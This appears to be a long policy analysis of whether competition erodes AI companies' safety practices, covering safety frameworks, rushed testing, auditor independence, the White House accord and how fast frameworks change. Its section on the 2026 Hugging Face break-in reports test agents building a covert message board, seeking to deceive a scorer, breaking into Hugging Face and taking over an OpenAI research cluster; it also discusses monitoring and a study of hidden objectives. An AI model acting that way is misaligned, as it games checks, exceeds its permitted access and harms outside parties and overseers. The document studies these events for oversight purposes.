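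The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.11). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that pooled all these situations also estimated an effect in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so someone should test the patterns again with new participants.

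The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the formal models are mostly about disasters that hit everyone.

Companies differ from these participants in ways that could push the results in either direction. They have boards, lawyers and weeks to think, which may make them less likely to retaliate on impulse. They also have far more than £2 at stake, and investors and staff who notice when they fall behind. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that participants tended to answer an unsafe move with another, since people often copy their opponent's last move in experiments with other repeated games.

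The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment couldn't make promises, inspect each other's work or agree to slow down. An experiment would test voluntary commitments much more directly if it gave some pairs a pledge with no penalty for breaking it and other pairs a pledge with a fine.

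## Signs of competitive pressure inside AI companies

In the formal models, companies cut safety effort when rivals are close. The evidence that real companies do the same varies a lot in quality. A company's own documents are the best guide to what it planned or admits, though the company chose what to put in them. Named employees put their reputations behind what they say, but some left on bad terms or now work for a competitor. Anonymous sources may know the most, but readers can't judge their motives.

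Most of this evidence is about OpenAI. Reporters cover it more closely than its rivals, so that doesn't make it the least careful company.

### Rivals in the written rules

The best documentary evidence of competitive pressure is a clause that OpenAI added in April 2025 to version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

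The condition about overall risk has the same weakness as Anthropic's marginal-risk standard, because a rival's unfiltered model would make almost any loosening look minor. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a stronger limit. If safeguards could be scored, and OpenAI were at 10 and the rival at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5, but the rival couldn't then use a similar clause to go lower. Standards could fall almost to the level of the least careful developer, but the clause wouldn't lead developers to keep lowering them in response to each other.

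The thresholds in Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 involve a similar comparison. The critical threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that only matches what rivals already offer arguably wouldn't meet that threshold, so a competitor's release could loosen Meta's rules without Meta invoking any clause. Meta has since weakened or dropped its pledge to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

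OpenAI doesn't appear to have made the public statement its clause requires, so it has probably never used the clause. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The clauses are good evidence that companies expect competition to affect their safeguards, but not that it already has.

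### Shorter tests and late documents

Reports of rushed testing come mostly from anonymous sources. Three people told the Washington Post that OpenAI's safety staff felt pressed to finish testing GPT-4o, its flagship model of May 2024, to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The tests took one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of the three as saying "We basically failed at the process", and adds that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

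OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The timing suggests that OpenAI considered Google's plans when choosing the date, though companies also set launch dates to suit customers, investors and their own convenience.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. According to TechBriefly's (2025) summary, testers had six months to review GPT-4 and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only two months in. A tester of o3, a later model, called the change "reckless". The report linked the rush to OpenAI's desire to stay ahead as competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek gained ground. OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster.

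Automation could explain much of the drop in testing time. GPT-4 is also a demanding comparison because it was a new kind of product, whereas later models arrive every few months and resemble their predecessors. But testers took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangers, and a few days of automated tests will mostly find problems that somebody already knew to look for. OpenAI doesn't routinely publish how long testers get, so outsiders can't tell whether testing periods have grown since.

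Late safety documents are easier to establish because anyone can compare the dates. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI left a similar gap that February when it released deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety document, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July.

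A late document doesn't prove that the testing was late, since staff may have finished the tests but not the write-up. Under SB 53, a developer that repeated these delays with a model above the law's computing threshold could now face a fine.

### What named and unnamed staff have said

The clearest statement by a named person comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, he called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said that OpenAI would move up some releases (Fortune, 2025). This shows that a rival changed OpenAI's schedule, but Altman didn't say whether the time came out of testing, marketing or something else.

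That month, Steven Adler, who had recently left OpenAI's safety staff, called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble. Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future AI systems, made a more specific complaint when he left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike saw the company's priorities from the inside, though he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. His complaint also doesn't by itself show competitive pressure, since a company with no rivals would want to sell products too.

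Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which draws on accounts from five anonymous people, reports that staff warned leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Two people said OpenAI has begun to change its approach to security.

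Some of those warnings came before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and the commercial race was much less intense then. Competition may have made the problem worse, but a fast-growing research company can have lax security even without competitors.

Many employees are willing to sign their names to a general worry about competition. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. The three wrote after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff in October 2026, and they say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whichever account is right, future complaints are now more likely to be anonymous.

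### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented safety failure at a frontier developer happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI and METR published long accounts of it on 26 August.

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training research models it didn't plan to release. OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work alone and offline, but they left each other notes in a shared store of software packages and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were already hijacking Hugging Face user accounts and looking for flaws in the site that month.

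On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' heavy use knocked out the software store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

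These tests asked agents to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. By 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks had set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

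The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had done it, so they looked for ways to deceive it. That search led them to Hugging Face, where they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into its servers between 10 and 12 July. They obtained a limited amount of private data. About 700 agents took part. Some others refused, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

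The agents next attacked OpenAI's network and by 19 July had full control of one of its research clusters. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The agents gained nothing in the test, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the codes.

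### Whether competition caused it

OpenAI blames training that rewarded some cheating, agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks, internal tests that lacked many of the safeguards that protect customers, and too slow a response to early warnings. It doesn't mention competition. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreed task was to study the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's handling of its own investigation or its planned fixes. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it offers little evidence of why people let them continue and can't settle whether competition was a factor.

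The best clue to competitive pressure is that OpenAI ran these tests without the systems it already had for checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Researchers must remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, but monitoring can run without interfering with the test.

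OpenAI said its new controls, which include more monitoring, would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing load of some parts of training, according to Fortune (2026). A company worried about its rivals has a reason to avoid that extra load. So does a company that trusts its test environment to contain agents, and OpenAI had tested and validated the environment it used.

Poor communication explains other parts of the story better than competitive pressure does. One team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff knew of it in June, yet the leaders handling the July outage didn't realise it existed. The tests also involved research models with no public launch date, although faster research helps a company compete too.

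OpenAI's organisation may be part of the problem. The company has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work on biological and cyber dangers into the teams that build its systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reasonably defends the change on the grounds that the people assessing a danger will work beside the engineers who can fix it. But it also cites a Financial Times report that repeated reshuffles have frustrated staff.

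OpenAI now requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during trial-and-error training, and when such models are tested. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In late August, after its two-week training pause, the company still had its largest planned trial-and-error training run with tools on hold. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI introduced them partly because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

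OpenAI accepted delays to its research while its rivals kept working, when it could have fixed the software and carried on. This suggests that it does not always put its competitive position first. But it slowed down only after its agents had broken into another company, so the episode provides little evidence about whether it would slow down because it predicted danger.

### How safety practices spread

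Competition could also push standards up. The main evidence is how quickly other companies followed Anthropic's September 2023 framework. OpenAI published one that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, both built around capability thresholds. By December 2025, eleven companies had followed Anthropic.

Public documents show this pattern, but the reasons for it are uncertain. METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before the Seoul summit, and the pledge made there probably prompted many of the later frameworks. Anthropic probably made frameworks easier to write by providing a model to copy. OpenAI's framework is the most likely to have resulted from direct pressure from a competitor, because it appeared before the Seoul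 pledge.

Filters that block help with biological weapons spread quickly too. Anthropic activated its stronger protections in May 2025, and OpenAI applied comparable ones to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online, in July. OpenAI could not have started from nothing after Anthropic's decision and finished in two months, and its April framework already required such safeguards at the "High" threshold. The two companies' models were reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time, which would have led to similar filters even if neither company had been watching the other.

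Still, the frameworks may have helped indirectly. Each company had publicly said what it would do at that level, so releasing a model without filters would have made it look careless beside its rivals. Customers did not obviously reward unfiltered models enough to deter companies from using filters. A company adopting filters before its own rules or test results called for them would be stronger evidence of a race to the top.

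Delayed releases are weaker evidence. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request, with officials approving access customer by customer. Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training that summer, just after discovering their agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Anthropic later postponed a training run, which shows restraint by one company but would count as upward pressure only if rivals slowed down in response.

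### Separating competition from other causes

Nobody can observe the same company with and without rivals. The closest comparison may be OpenAI's six months of testing for GPT-4, which began when the company had few commercial competitors, but one product can't establish a baseline. A company might run a short test today because of competition, a sincere belief that the model is safe, bad planning or better tools, and the people involved may not know which mattered most.

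These explanations do make different predictions about how testing time should vary:

| Main cause of short tests | Days of testing per release | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Fall when a rival is about to launch and recover when the company has a clear lead | Managers shorten tests they had already planned |
| Optimism about risk | Follow the company's own estimate of the danger, whatever rivals do | Short tests appear in the original plan |
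| Poor management | Vary with no clear link to rivals or risk | Similar lapses occur in work with no launch date |
| Better tools | Fall steadily as automation improves | Testers cover as much as before, and users find no more problems after release |

To check for competitive pressure, researchers would need to know when each model was ready for testing, how long testers had the released version, and what problems emerged later. They could then compare this information with rivals' launch dates. For example, if a company tested ten models for an average of 15 days each, but tested another ten for only 6 days when launching them within two weeks of a competitor's release, this would suggest that competition had shortened testing.

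Shorter testing after a rival's launch might be a misleading sign of competitive pressure, because a company may respond to a big launch with a minor update, which needs less testing. Comparing planned and actual testing time would help. If a company scheduled 15 days of testing and cut it to 6 after a rival's announcement, optimism or better tools would be unlikely to explain the cut, unless early results had been unusually reassuring.

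DeepSeek's release in January 2025 is a good case for checking whether competitive pressure shortens testing, because OpenAI didn't control its timing and Altman said publicly that he would respond. For the releases it moved forward, OpenAI could compare the number of days of testing it had planned beforehand with the number it completed. It could publish both numbers without revealing how its models work.

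Even complete records would probably understate the effect of competition. They would show how much a company speeds up when a rival's launch is close, but not how much constant competition may have already shortened its normal schedule.

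## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they check

A company's testing schedules and internal messages could show whether competition had shortened its tests, but outsiders rarely see them. In autumn 2026 several American developers promised to give some outsiders access. Anthropic said it would admit embedded evaluators, and six companies agreed at the White House to use external auditors. If these evaluators and auditors can report honestly, they might reduce the companies' conflict of interest without any new law.

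Evaluators' honesty depends largely on who chooses them, who pays them, who can withdraw their access and who decides what they may publish. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $2 million a year and would normally keep it for another four years. The evaluator finds a serious problem and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that reporting it will end the contract, so reporting costs it $4 million on average. If it keeps quiet, it loses money only if someone else later exposes the problem. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that, and exposure would do $50 million of damage to the evaluator's reputation, keeping quiet costs $2.5 million on average. A purely self-interested evaluator would keep quiet. It would report the problem if the chance of exposure rose above 8 per cent, or if the company had no say in who got the contract.

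Nonprofit evaluators that charge nothing can come under similar pressure. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted computing credits and free use of their models. Much of its work depends on access that companies grant, so a company can punish METR for a critical report by withdrawing that access.

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private, such as details that would help someone build a weapon. But if a company can also suppress embarrassing findings, readers can't put much trust in a favourable report.

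### The government as evaluator

A government can pay its own evaluators. In June 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Officials choose the reviewers and taxpayers pay them, so companies have little financial influence over the reviews. But a company can decline to take part, and the public can't see what the reviewers test for because the framework the administration drew up in August is private.

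Government reviewers can also have interests of their own. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and describes Amodei as a bogeyman to the president's movement. Such an administration might go easy on the industry as a whole but be too hard on Anthropic. In June the administration intervened in releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, and as long as the framework stays private, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to both companies.

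### What the White House accord requires

News reports use two names for the document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it under the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Both reports give the same date, signatories and contents. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

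The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. They made four commitments:

- Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
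- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already did several of these things.

The auditor determines whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company designs its monitoring to check a tenth of what its agents do, and the system reliably does that, the control is working as intended even though it could miss a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

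The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

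These dates fall in an awkward order. A company may hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor will apply, and the board committee may hold its first review before any audit is complete.

The accord does poorly on all four conditions of independence. The company chooses and hires the auditor and can end the arrangement. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company has not promised to publish them. The auditor could be much more independent if the committee also did the hiring. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to have a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, appoint their financial auditors. The six companies could adopt the same practice for safety auditors without waiting for Congress.

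Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might review controls it helped design, or agree to examine so little that customers mistake a short list of findings for evidence that there are few problems. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent reviews of the auditors' own work. The gaps she describes are real, though her company sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules.

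Private bodies have started to fill some of these gaps. Deutscher points to an auditing standard that the startup AIUC developed with advice from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives at large corporations. Desai describes a newer service that combines AIUC's quarterly technical tests of AI agents with a conventional audit of security controls. This should help businesses that buy AI agents, but it is less clear that it would help anyone judge a research model that the developer never sells.

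Duball reports that Trump told reporters these models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily, which would be a reason to doubt outside checks altogether. He described the difficulty fairly, but METR's small team still reconstructed much of the Hugging Face break-in. A better defence of the accord is that it is only a start, as Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four commitments into law, and Londoño sees the accord as a route to an industry standard for self-regulation.

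Karpf's objection to letting Anthropic shape the law applies even more strongly to the accord, because the companies will meet regularly to set the standards for their own audits. Duball notes that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies Karpf would rely on. The companies can reasonably argue that few outsiders know enough to write technical standards. That is a reason to consult the companies, but they could still let someone else make the final decision.

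### Evaluators who stay inside

An auditor who visits once a year must rely heavily on documents. An embedded evaluator could be in the building when a manager cuts a planned test from 15 days to 6, and could ask why. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators may therefore be more useful than the audits in the accord.

Full access also makes evaluators better at finding problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and failed. The study used a single model with a deliberately planted flaw, so it shows that access can matter, but not how often evaluators would find a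 flaw that arose by accident.

American nuclear regulators have long used a similar arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. The plants' owners cover the cost through fees, but the commission employs the inspectors and decides where they work. Inspectors have a legal right to enter the plant, and the commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

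Anthropic's evaluators lack that legal protection. The company invited them and no law requires it to keep them, so an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to be agreeable. Daily contact with staff can also make evaluators agreeable, even when nobody threatens to remove them. Bank regulators also place examiners inside large banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Anthropic could lower this risk by letting another organisation choose the evaluators, giving them fixed terms, and agreeing in advance that they may say publicly if it asks them to leave early.

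### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is the best recent example of what an invited reviewer can do. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

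METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

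METR could not establish that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which is a serious limitation. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. A reassuring result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if the methods catch a high risk 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 5 per cent if they catch it half the time.

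METR's agreement also gives little assurance about the next model, because the agreement rests on the current model's limited capabilities and the next one will be more capable. Anthropic would need better evidence about its safeguards for that model.

The review is a point in favour of voluntary arrangements. Anthropic let METR see unpublished material, and METR published a conclusion that was unflattering in several respects. The two organisations also handled secrets sensibly. Readers can't see the withheld examples, but METR told them how the examples had shifted its view, which is much more informative than an unexplained redaction. Redactions would do far less harm if companies always allowed this.

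This is only one review, though, and its overall verdict agreed with Anthropic's. Nobody yet knows whether a company would be as open with a reviewer who was about to call the risk unacceptable with a release pending. Anthropic also had no obligation to act on the criticism.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI that same month shows how easily this can go wrong.

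OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and called their handling of sensitive information a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.

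Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly right. An employee may share more than the rules allow while trying to help an evaluator, and a company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have been a nuisance. OpenAI could ask someone both sides trust to read the messages and publish a short finding on whether the researchers gave METR anything it wasn't entitled to.

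The dispute will probably make OpenAI's staff more cautious about talking to METR, and California's SB 53 offers them limited help. It protects staff who report certain concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but not staff who report them to a private evaluator. Legislators could extend the protection to cover reports to approved evaluators. Companies could meanwhile give their staff written permission to answer an evaluator's questions, with clear exceptions for things like passwords and model weights.

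### An experiment with pollution auditors

The evidence about auditors in other industries is much better. The strongest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor check their emissions every year. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and the report went to the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also returned to some factories unannounced to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the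 second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and were more truthful under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. In response, the factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

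The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But it suggests that a legal duty to be audited isn't enough, because factories in the usual system had to send audit reports to a regulator that could close factories, and the reports were still often false. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois's new law, might not have helped much, because an auditor who hoped for next year's contract would still have had a reason to please the factory.

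### When auditors compete for customers

Governments and companies sometimes hope that having more auditors in the market will lead to better audits. Research on other markets suggests that this depends on who chooses the auditor.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State, where drivers choose the garage and want to pass. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Because the state restricted what garages could charge, leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

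Auditors could compete on price for AI companies' business because audit fees aren't fixed, but an audit costs so little compared with training a frontier model that a discount would hardly matter to the customer. A favourable report could matter a great deal. Auditors also have very few potential customers. An auditor that offends OpenAI may lose a sixth of the companies covered by the accord, whereas a garage that fails one car loses one driver among thousands.

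Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers usually pay, are a closer comparison. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of a third agency, Fitch, into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries and years where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default.

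This finding is less secure than the one from Gujarat, because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted for lasting differences between industries, they found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The New York results are also correlations, though they draw on a very large number of tests and the pattern of lost customers fits the explanation well. The studies give no reason to expect competition among AI auditors to make them strict, though they don't prove that it would make them lenient.

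### Which features would work for AI

The table compares the two Gujarat systems with the federal review and the accord.

| | Federal review of AI models | White House accord | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, reformed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The government | The company | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The company | The factory | A central fund |
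| Can the company refuse access? | Yes | Yes | No, the law requires audits | No, the law requires audits |
| Who gets the findings? | The government | A committee of the company's board | The regulator | The regulator |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | No public rule | Not required | Not routinely | Yes, at random |

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Each developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and the fund could pay evaluators regardless of their findings.

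Random assignment is also feasible, and Anthropic's proposal for federal law includes it. Only a few organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model well, and some would be ineligible because they had recently worked for the company. But even with three candidates, an evaluator gains nothing by being lenient if leniency can't improve its chances of being picked again. Related work would need to be assigned randomly too, because if a company can reward a lenient evaluator with a consulting contract, much of the incentive to be lenient returns.

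Repeat checks are harder to use for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. An engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney to see whether the auditor's number was right, but two competent and honest teams could test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is. Some parts of an evaluation are still easy to recheck, such as whether the company ran the tests it listed, whether the monitoring was switched on, and whether a given prompt gets past a filter.

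Supervisors could also test evaluators by planting flaws in models, as in the experiment with four teams. If an evaluator received ten such models over several years and found the flaws in six, readers would know roughly how far to trust its favourable reports. Readers don't have this information about any AI evaluator today. Accidental flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the figure would probably overstate the evaluator's ability, but it would be much better than having no figure.

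### What companies could do without a law

Companies could adopt most of these features voluntarily. The six signatories of the accord already plan to meet regularly, and they could agree to create a common fund and a lottery. Each could also sign a contract guaranteeing its evaluators access and the right to publish for, say, two years.

Meta has tried something similar for social media by creating an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. In 2019 it put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that Meta couldn't punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding that money. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), board member Suzanne Nossel draws on her experience to consider what AI oversight would require. The board does well on pay and publication, since the trust funds it and it publishes its rulings. Meta also agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts.

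However, Meta kept control of its general rules. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful conduct and announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily, but could only recommend that it study their effects. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a secure contract could report truthfully that a company had broken its framework, and the company could respond by rewriting the framework.

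A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, and a developer that expected a bad report would have the most reason to stay out. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm from AI. He may be right that evaluators can't reduce it alone, because they have no power to stop a release. But if a law required audits and let each company pick and pay its own auditor, the reports could be as unreliable as the audits of Gujarat's factories were before the experiment.

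## Whether voluntary frameworks improve faster than laws

Companies' freedom to rewrite their frameworks limits what evaluators can achieve, but it is also the main advantage that supporters claim for voluntary rules. Because the revision dates are public, it is fairly easy to check whether companies change their rules faster than legislatures do, but harder to tell whether the changes were improvements.

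### Counting revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, and OpenAI had published two versions of its own by August 2026, when it announced a rewrite.

| Framework | First version | Latest version | Revisions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 (3.4) | 8 | 4 months |
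| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 (3.1) | 3 | 8 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 (2) | 1 | 16 months |

The average pace of Anthropic's revisions is misleading, because five of the eight came between February and July 2026, and the company described several of the eight as minor. It has rewritten the policy thoroughly only twice, after 13 months and then after another 16. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as the latest, so the policy does not include the company's autumn decisions to admit embedded evaluators and to wait before using new models for research.

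OpenAI has been much slower. In August 2026, the company said its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and most of the document still dated from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using that framework when it designated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to its *Path to Astra*.

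### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

However, the 2021 proposal had no specific duties for makers of general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of those after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and agreed on them about a year later, in December 2023. Another 32 months passed before anyone could enforce them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

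California needed two attempts to pass a frontier AI safety law. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

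SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, which is shorter than the wait for either of Anthropic's major rewrites. The EU's Code of Practice, which is closer to a company framework than a statute is, took about ten months and three public drafts. Companies are faster at small corrections. Anthropic fixed an ambiguous definition in version 3.0 within 37 days, which no legislature is likely to match. For major changes, companies' speed advantage is smaller than supporters of voluntary frameworks usually suggest.

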